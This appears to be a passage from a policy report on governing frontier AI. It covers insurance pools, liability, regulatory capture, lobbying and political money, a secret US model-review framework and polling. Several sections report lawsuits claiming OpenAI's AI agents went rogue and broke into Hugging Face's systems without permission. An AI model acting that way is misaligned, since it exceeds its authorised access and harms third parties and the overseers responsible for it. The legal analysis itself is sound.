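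Some insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A law can forbid such exclusions in compulsory policies, but it can't make insurers sell those policies. If nobody offered the required cover, the mandate would amount to a ban on frontier development. Legislators should decide whether they would accept that outcome before they pass a mandate.

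Nuclear power offers a partial model for insuring AI. American insurers formed pools to cover reactors in the 1950s, when they had almost no accidents to learn from. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator now buys about $500m of cover. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to roughly $160m per reactor, which no insurer has to hold in advance. This brings the total to about $16bn.

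A similar pool could give AI developers a reason to watch one another. Suppose the invented firm and four others each owed $20bn after an accident at any of them. If the firm skipped the test, the other four's combined expected losses would rise by $1.2bn. They could gain by admitting the firm to the pool only if it ran the test, or even by covering the test's $0.4bn net cost to the firm. A neutral body would need to do the inspections, though, because rivals could use them to steal secrets or slow a competitor.

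The nuclear precedent also has a drawback, because Price-Anderson limits the industry's total liability and victims depend on Congress for anything above the limit. The limit made insurers and investors more willing to take part, but a similar one for AI would reduce how much a rich developer could lose. The $16bn limit is also less than the $27bn needed in the invented example, let alone the cost of an accident that killed millions of people. Only rules that apply before the accident can help with harms on that scale.

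### Proving that an AI system caused the harm

Liability also fails if victims can't show who harmed them. A criminal might plan an attack using two companies' models and public websites that could have supplied the same advice. Each company could argue that its model made no difference.

In a 1980 case about a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it, California's Supreme Court let victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer recover damages from several manufacturers, in proportion to their market shares. The same rule would compensate people harmed by an AI system whose developer they can't identify, but it would weaken the incentive to be careful, since a careful developer would pay for its rivals' accidents. Requiring developers to keep logs, and treating missing logs as evidence against them, would better preserve that incentive.

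According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a California law in force since January bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, or that no one could have foreseen it.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The first major test of that law concerns the Hugging Face attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit advocacy group, sued OpenAI and its foundation on 29 September 2026. The suit is not a class action by injured users. Bot Mutiny reported that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

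The attack is well documented, so causation is easier to prove here than in most cases. Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" may be harder. LASST argues that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The May and June warnings partly support this, but knowing that agents have misbehaved is different from knowing that they will attack a particular company. LASST may also have to show that it suffered a loss from the attack, which Hugging Face could do more easily.

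California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it had produced since July.

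These remedies avoid some of the limits of compensation. A judge can order a company to change its practices before a catastrophe happens, and the order works even if the company has few assets. LASST has also asked for an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. But a judge then has to decide which safeguards are adequate, which requires the technical knowledge that liability was supposed to leave to the company.

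An order to give up profits deters little if it covers only the $0.4bn that the hypothetical firm gained by skipping the test. It would deter much more if the court counted all the profits from a model that OpenAI had trained unsafely. Both suits are at an early stage, so developers can't yet know how much a loss of control would cost them.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In the prospectus it had to give investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic doubted whether insurers had the expertise. That doubt matters as much as a possible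 shortage of capacity, because an insurer that can't tell good testing from bad can't reward good testing with a lower premium.

Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5bn copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reported that Anthropic disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others for certain losses without a fixed limit. Such indemnities give a developer more to lose when the people they cover suffer losses, but they don't necessarily protect bystanders.

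Anthropic also warned that AI agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Companies have a reason to list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over omissions, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the losses are.

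## Protecting the regulator from the companies it oversees

Courts and insurers cannot cover the largest harms from AI, so protecting the public from those harms depends heavily on officials who inspect developers and report what they find. These officials are agents too, and the public can't see how thoroughly they inspect or what they leave out of their reports. The companies they oversee may also have more to offer them than the public does.

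In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He drew on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which holds that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. The invented firm gains $0.4bn by skipping the $1bn test. Everyone else would gain $2.4bn if it ran the test, but that is about $7 for each of 340 million Americans. The firm can afford to hire lobbyists to rewrite a draft rule that few people would read for $7.

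Stigler's claim was too sweeping. Powerful consumer groups emerged in the 1970s, and economists came to accept a broader theory in which officials weigh competing interests and do not always favour business.

### Paying an official to stay silent

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, treated capture as an agency problem with three parties: Congress, a regulatory agency and a firm. It works like this:

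1. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, but Congress does not.
2. The agency investigates. It sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs and sometimes finds nothing.
3. The agency reports to Congress. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found and say that it found nothing.
4. Congress decides what to pay the firm. If Congress doesn't know that costs are low, the firm makes an extra profit.

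The firm will therefore pay for silence if silence is cheap enough. Let *D* be what the firm loses if the agency reports the truth, *w* the extra reward that the agency gets for reporting it, and *k* what the firm must spend to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. The firm can't profitably buy silence if

*k* × *w* ≥ *D*.

*k* is above 1 because a bribe can lead to prosecution, and because an official may value a lavish dinner at less than it cost.

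An AI regulator that colluded with a firm would hide bad test results instead of low costs, but the same condition applies. Suppose an official discovers that the invented firm skipped its test, and reporting this would force the firm to run it, at a loss of $0.4bn. If the firm has to spend $40 to give the official a benefit worth $1, it could offer a benefit worth up to $10m, so the public must make an honest report worth at least that much to the official. Penalties that deter cheating also make the official's silence more valuable to the firm. If the report brought the $1.6bn fine discussed earlier as well, the firm would lose $2bn, and the reward would have to be at least $50m.

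No government pays its inspectors $10m for a report. Professional pride can supply part of the reward, and the public can also give more officials access to the evidence. If five officials each had proof that the firm skipped the test, the firm would have to buy off all five, so a reward of $2m each would be enough.

Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress should reduce what the firm gains from the regulator's silence, even though this weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. An AI regulator could do something similar by responding to bad results with graduated restrictions instead of choosing between full approval and a ban. But a mild response to a dangerous result deters less.

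They also found that pressure from opposing groups can add up instead of cancelling out. In one version of the model, the firm wants the agency to hide proof that its costs are low, while local residents want it to hide proof that they are high, because the firm produces and pollutes less when Congress doesn't know its costs. In AI, a developer might want an agency to hide an alarming result, and a group that wants development stopped might want it to hide a reassuring one.

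The model assumes that Congress serves the public faithfully, which Laffont and Tirole called an oversimplification. It also treats the agency's chance of finding proof as fixed, but a real agency can please a company without hiding anything, by never running the test that might reveal a problem. Rewards for reporting may not prevent that, which is another reason to require a minimum number of inspections.

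### Rewards other than bribes

Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon. A firm can instead offer an official a later job, friendship or freedom from public criticism. It can also donate to politicians with influence over the agency. They quoted J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers who are too strict with contractors may damage their chances of a second career.

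Jobs at the firms they oversee may influence regulators even more than bribes do. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, pointed out that everyone can see whom a firm hires. Each lenient official who gets a good job shows the next one that the firm rewards leniency, which a secret payment cannot do.

Companies can also reward regulators more subtly, with information and esteem. A government institute that depends on developers for early access to models is under the same pressure as a private evaluator to avoid quarrelling with them. An official may enjoy speaking at a company's conference or being on first-name terms with a famous chief executive, and still sincerely believe they are independent.

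### Interviews with AI policy experts

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways to influence policy, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI.

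| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would make America lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying through trade associations |
| Academia | 10 | Funding laboratories or giving them computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses of AI |
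| Status | 7 | Encouraging officials to defer to prominent executives and engineers |
| Media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising to fund candidates who oppose regulation |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about having rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger Stigler's followers usually stress.

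The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel was important, but not how much influence it gave companies. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list may have prompted some of their answers. Interviews also can't establish that a company's influence changed a policy, or that the change was bad for the public. Wei and colleagues called something capture only if both were true, and their interviewees named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve.

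A later study of news coverage reached a harsher conclusion. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes 27 established patterns of "corporate capture", with techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are useful for finding companies' tactics, but those tactics may not have worked.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

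American agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. They left out attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, then used language models to identify the sources each comment cited.

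Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with technical material, since their comments should then have been full of references. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses cited mostly websites, while trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did.

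Commenters in every group commonly cited their own work. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, made 55% of these self-citations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

These results are evidence against one route to capture, but only weak evidence about who has influence. A developer's private test results may sway an agency more than fifty citations. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether comments changed the rules, because many of the proposals had not yet led to rules. They also described civil society groups as "honest brokers" who keep policymakers' options open, because the groups cited many kinds of sources. But the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported, and an advocate can cite many kinds of sources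 in support of a single policy.

### Lobbying and political money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5m on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9m in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5m, Microsoft about $5m, Anthropic $3.53m and OpenAI $2.22m (Financial Times figures, cited in digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*).

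These totals include lobbying on subjects such as data centres, so they overstate what the companies spend on safety rules. Even so, they are small compared with what a rule can cost a company. The hypothetical firm could justify spending $7.5m if this reduced the chance of a compulsory test by two percentage points.

Companies and their leaders have put far more money into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals have given political groups more than $180m ahead of the November 2026 midterms. Much of the campaigning came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

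Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that two political networks spent $50.7m on primaries. OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded the larger one, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation than Leading the Future does. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1m, and Anthropic has given millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money isn't used on elections. The two networks spent $21.3m of their total supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature.

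Leading the Future then became more cautious. It had spent only $7.4m on general election races by 26 October and still had $34m in cash, according to The Intercept's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge attributed the change to a public backlash against AI. But unspent money can also influence legislators, because those considering a strict bill know the network could spend it against them.

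Voters may learn little about AI policy from these campaigns. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

Public First's funding shows that some money supports stricter AI rules, so the head of one AI safety group exaggerated in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Public First's best-known backers are a developer and its chief executive, so even the campaign for stricter rules depends partly on a company that those rules would cover.

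### Staff and budgets at public testing institutes

A regulator that can't evaluate a model itself has to trust the people who built it. The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce the government launched with £100m in 2023. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10m for the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These are early budgets, but they are tiny compared with the roughly $800bn Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power.

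The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 a year in 2025, while a senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times as much, including shares. This gap makes it harder for regulators to recruit experts, and gives those who do join a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Low pay has not prevented good recruitment, however. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) blamed fixed pay scales and slow hiring for keeping experts out of government, but acknowledged that both institutes had by most accounts hired well. The concession is somewhat more credible because Ball opposes a central AI regulator.

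Ball was more worried about unreliable budgets. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on AI chips, which both parties support. Yet Congress had not given it enough money to do the job properly, and it relied on outdated computer systems. An AI regulator with strong legal powers could still lack the staff to use them.

### Three arguments about capture

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for new technologies tend to entrench large companies, because those companies are organised enough to shape them. Compliance costs can have the same effect. A $10m audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10bn, but 20% for one that takes in $50m. Dickinson would rather let courts apply long-standing law on fraud, injury and contracts. That would avoid creating new rules that the industry could capture, but it would not solve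 the judgment-proof problem.

Exempting small developers from the strictest duties, as SB 53 does, reduces the risk that regulation will entrench large ones. One interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study also doubted that regulation could be much of a barrier to a business that already requires "billion-dollar training runs".

Others see accusations of capture as a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, are among the political donors that Campaign Legal Center names. A self-serving accusation can still be correct, so the motive is a reason to check the accusation rather than dismiss it.

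Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. He worries more about other groups, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, which all have reasons to slow AI down. A powerful central regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They might, for example, ask it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball would leave such disputes to legislators and let developers choose among competing private overseers.

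This is a good argument against giving one agency power over every use of AI, but a much weaker one against an agency that deals only with catastrophic risks, because a lawyer worried about competition would have little use for such an agency. Ball's competing private overseers would face the same temptation to be lenient as IVOs.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

A regulator may agree with a company because the company is right. Reiss (2014) objected to calling close relationships between regulators and industry "capture", because the word hides the benefits of those relationships. Companies often have information nobody else has, and they share it more readily with a friendly regulator.

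When a company proposes a rule, a regulator can first check how much the rule would burden that company. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would force competitors to catch up without requiring the large companies to change anything. OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53 partly passes this check because it would have required the company to report attacks like the one on Hugging Face, though not break-ins confined to its own systems.

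When a company backs a rule that would cost it money, that is evidence of its sincerity, but a rule that helps the company backing it can still be good. In the two-firm example, requiring both firms to run the test would save each of them $0.5bn and make the public safer. A company might also back an expensive rule because it would hurt smaller rivals more. A legislator should therefore compare what the rule would cost the company with what it would cost rivals, and compare both with the harm it would prevent.

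How the regulator reached its decision also matters. Officials who acted honestly should be able to give reasons an outsider can check and explain why they rejected opposing evidence. If a draft changed after a private meeting, they should be able to say what they learned there.

An agency's enforcement record is harder to interpret, because few reported violations could mean either that officials are ignoring them or that inspections are deterring them. Surprise re-checks by another body can distinguish the two, as they did for Gujarat's auditors. If the re-checks keep finding problems that the agency's inspectors missed, and nearly all the mistakes favour the same companies, capture becomes a plausible explanation.

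### Remedies and their limits

**Cooling-off periods** make officials wait before joining a company they oversaw. Suppose a developer would pay a departing official $1m a year more than the government for ten years. A two-year wait only cuts that reward from $10m to $8m. A much longer ban would remove more of the reward but discourage experts from entering government. De Chiara and Schwarz found that making the wait depend on what the official reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. For example, an official who had reported a violation could join the company at once, while one who had cleared the company would have to wait. The regulator would need to guard against officials inventing violations to escape the wait.

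These rules also miss some kinds of influence. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Limits on lobbying former colleagues would be more relevant to such a case than limits on taking a job.

In-house experts let a regulator find problems that a company has not disclosed and recognise misleading answers. They are also the officials developers most want to hire. Higher pay would attract more of them and make the job more worth keeping. Governments cannot match the companies' pay, but they can offer interesting work and access to several developers' models. Several experts should examine each important result, so that no one person can suppress it.

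A public register of meetings shows whom officials are meeting. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry, a figure nobody could have calculated without a register. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency was enough, and one thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. A register would be more useful if it included the documents companies supplied, so that others could challenge them. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish the date, topic and attendees.

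Levies could fund a regulator as well as auditors. Legislators would set a formula, such as a share of revenue, and the money would go to the regulator automatically, so the companies could not control the funding. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $5bn of revenue would raise $5m, enough for one inspection in the invented example. But a regulator funded this way gains when the companies grow, so the formula should guarantee a minimum budget even if revenue falls.

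**Funded public advocates** would argue for people who each have too little at stake to hire a lobbyist. Laffont and Tirole's companion paper on regulatory institutions models hearings at which advocacy groups can challenge a proposed rule after a regulator has sided with industry. How much this helps depends partly on how well the groups spot the problem.

In AI, advocates probably need access more than help with citations, since Tran and colleagues found that civil society groups already cite more evidence than businesses do. The law could give advocates the right to see a developer's confidential test results, question the regulator's staff and appeal decisions. A fixed public fund should pay for their work, and neither the regulator nor the companies should be able to dismiss an advocate who embarrasses them.

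## Keeping governments answerable to the public

A regulator that resists pressure from every company can still fail the public, because its government has aims of its own. Ministers want to win elections, officials want to avoid scandal, and both usually want their country to grow richer and stay ahead of its rivals. Voters are supposed to hold them accountable, but have little reason to study how well the government oversees AI.

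Olson's theory of collective action helps explain why. In the invented example, the $1bn test is worth about $7 to each American. If one vote had a one in ten million chance of deciding whether firms must run the test, a voter who cared only about their own $7 would gain far less than a cent by studying the question, while one who cared about everyone's gains would value the vote at $240, which might justify an evening's reading. But an election settles hundreds of questions at once, and even public-spirited voters can't study them all.

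Voters also rarely give credit for an accident that did not happen. If a minister makes the invented firm run the test, users notice the delay, but nobody can point to the disaster the test may have prevented. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

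Governments also have goals for AI that conflict with caution. In May 2026 the prevailing view inside the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Seeking a lead in AI betrays the public if officials accept more risk for it than the public would, but the aim itself does not, since many voters share it.

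A government that serves its own citizens faithfully can still allow too much risk, because some of the harm falls abroad. Like the firm, a country gains from the test only if an accident would cost it at least $67bn, a third of the total harm. If the harm fell evenly on ten countries, each would bear only a tenth of it, and the firm's own government would have no selfish reason to require the test.

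### Over-cautious regulation

Regulators can also be too strict, and drug approval is the standard example. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became a national hero for refusing in 1960 and 1961 to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries. An official who delays a good drug seldom faces blame, because the patients it would have helped usually never find out.

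Congress tightened the drug law in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients and had cost them more than it saved. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the change had caused.

A single rule can be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Drug regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a new drug that does not work. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what chance regulators should accept to do patients the most good. It was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, but less than 2.5% for prostate cancer.

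An AI regulator that expected blame for accidents but not for delays would make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it ordered the invented firm to spend a second $1bn on testing. At the rate assumed earlier, this would cut the risk from 0.5% to about 0.13% and prevent $0.75bn of expected harm, which is less than the $1bn spent.

Deadlines limit delay but create a risk of rushed decisions. Congress gave the FDA target dates for its drug reviews in 1992, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. The finding is still a reason to be careful with the 30-day limit on the government's new reviews of AI models, particularly if a review has found something that would take longer to investigate.

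### Patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can't check every decision an agency makes. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to watch agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain to Congress, the agency or the courts, and it acts when they complain.

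McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarms", where they respond to other people's complaints, to "police patrols", where they look for problems themselves. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that trouble nobody, whereas complaints direct them to decisions that trouble someone. Other people also do most of the watching, and a legislator who responds gets credit from whoever complained.

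This works for everyday AI errors, which produce plenty of annoyed customers, but it works badly for catastrophic risks. Suppose an agency quietly lets the invented firm skip the test on ten releases in a row. The chance of no accident would still be 82%, compared with 95% if the firm had run every test, so Congress could learn very little from a clean record. An alarm would sound only after a $200bn accident had happened.

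Someone also has to notice the harm and connect it to the agency. Hugging Face could report the July attack because it was the victim and found the intruders. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no outsider would have been able to complain. If officials had known about the damage and done nothing, Congress would probably not have heard about their inaction either.

Complaints can also bias an agency. A developer knows at once when a rule is too strict and has the resources to object, but people endangered by a lenient decision don't know they are the ones at risk until an accident happens. An agency that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to be lax before the first disaster. Afterwards it may move towards the excessive caution seen in drug approval.

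Legislators can learn of problems earlier by requiring reports of near-misses. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, recommended both mandatory and voluntary reporting of harmful AI behaviour, partly because such reporting needs few staff and little technical capacity. They pointed to the FDA's system for reporting bad reactions to drugs as a precedent. For the most serious risks, Congress would also need to look for problems itself, for example by reviewing a random sample of the models an agency has cleared each year. It would need technical staff to do this well, but it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

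### The unpublished US framework

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report an agency's failures, works only if those outsiders know what the agency is supposed to do. The Trump administration has not allowed them to know this about its system for vetting frontier models.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directed officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release and let selected "trusted partners" use it early. The order rules out mandatory licensing,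 although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations, according to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). After this, a company may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly said in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) that once the White House considers a model a security risk, its developer has no real room to refuse.

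Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went over the framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Google also attended. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement. People briefed on the framework told reporters that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, seem to be exempt. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the reviews, and Gao reported that no single department was in charge.

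The administration offered one of its two defences of its secrecy in August, when an unnamed White House official acknowledged to Axios that the material was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026). This shows only that the government felt no duty to publish.

The government made its other defence in court. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government told it that all 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, were exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld the seven-page framework partly on the grounds that releasing it could harm national security, and 28 messages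 naming trusted partners partly on the grounds that the names come from companies' confidential customer lists. Protect Democracy had argued that the order makes only the benchmarking process secret. The national security exemption applies to classified records, so it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the official was speaking imprecisely or someone classified the framework later.

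### What smaller developers fear

Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that the framework could favour the largest companies. If customers see government review as a seal of approval, they may avoid models that cannot get one. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models. The exemption could also help these companies by sparing them a 30-day wait. Without the framework's text, they can't tell which effect will be larger.

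Some small companies attended the August meeting, but Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. Early knowledge of the rules is worth money to a company planning its next release, even if the rules are fair.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime", while Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is too strict, too weak or about right. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders also don't know whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments,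 which matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, among others.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this information should stay secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led 28 groups in asking Trump to publish the framework, conceded that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it. The five senators had asked for an unclassified answer to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. Separating the material in this way would meet most of the legitimate concerns:

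| Information | Reason for secrecy | What the government could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and thresholds | Developers could train a model to score just below the threshold | The kinds of ability it tests |
| Names of trusted partners | Hackers could target companies that hold unreleased models | How it chooses partners, and their names after release |
| Results for each model | Details could help attackers | Whether it reviewed the model and asked for changes |
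| Legal authority | Lawyers' advice is confidential | The laws it relies on |
| Who decides, by when, and how a company can appeal | None that is obvious | All of it |

The last row matters most for accountability. If officials have never published a deadline or a standard, nobody can show that they missed one. Likewise, nobody could show that the invented firm had broken its promise, because it promised only to keep its risk "acceptable".

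### What the public wants

American polls have found strong support for AI regulation, although the result depends on the question:

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%; go faster 9% |
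| Pew Research Center, published in 2025 | 5,410 adults, August 2024 | Is the greater worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%; too far 21% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | Only once proven safe and controllable, or never: 64% |

Gallup's question is the most useful of the three because it includes a trade-off. When the same survey asked only whether AI safety should be subject to rules, 97% agreed, which shows how little can be learned from a question without one. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superhuman AI, so its result deserves more caution.

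Opinion seems to have moved further in that direction since then. Gold reported in September 2026 that polls showed growing support for AI safety guardrails and growing opposition to new data centres. The demand also crosses party lines. In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful models.

No federal statute requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a frontier model, and both the June framework and the September accord are voluntary. California and New York require large developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but the developers write the rules themselves. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

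This gap could exist even if legislators are not failing the public. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs rules may care far more about prices or health care when voting, and may reject a particular rule after hearing its drawbacks. Legislators may agree that regulation is needed but disagree in good faith about its form. American law-making is also slow by design. In 2012 the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies and found that state governments did what the majority wanted only about half the time, so gaps are common even on subjects with no AI lobby and no national security secrets.

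Better evidence of failure would be a gap that persisted after voters had heard the drawbacks and ranked the issue highly, or legislators who gave one reason for blocking a bill in public and another in private. Deliberative polls could provide evidence of such a gap, since they give a random sample of citizens balanced briefings and time with experts before asking their views. Evidence of legislators' private reasons usually has to come from leaked or published records.

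### Means of control

**Publication duties** are the cheapest remedy, and they make the others work better. The law should require an agency to publish its rules without waiting for a request. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for a refusal, nearly as long as three 30-day reviews. A duty to publish will be weak if officials can classify whatever embarrasses them, so someone outside the agency should be able to challenge each claim of secrecy.

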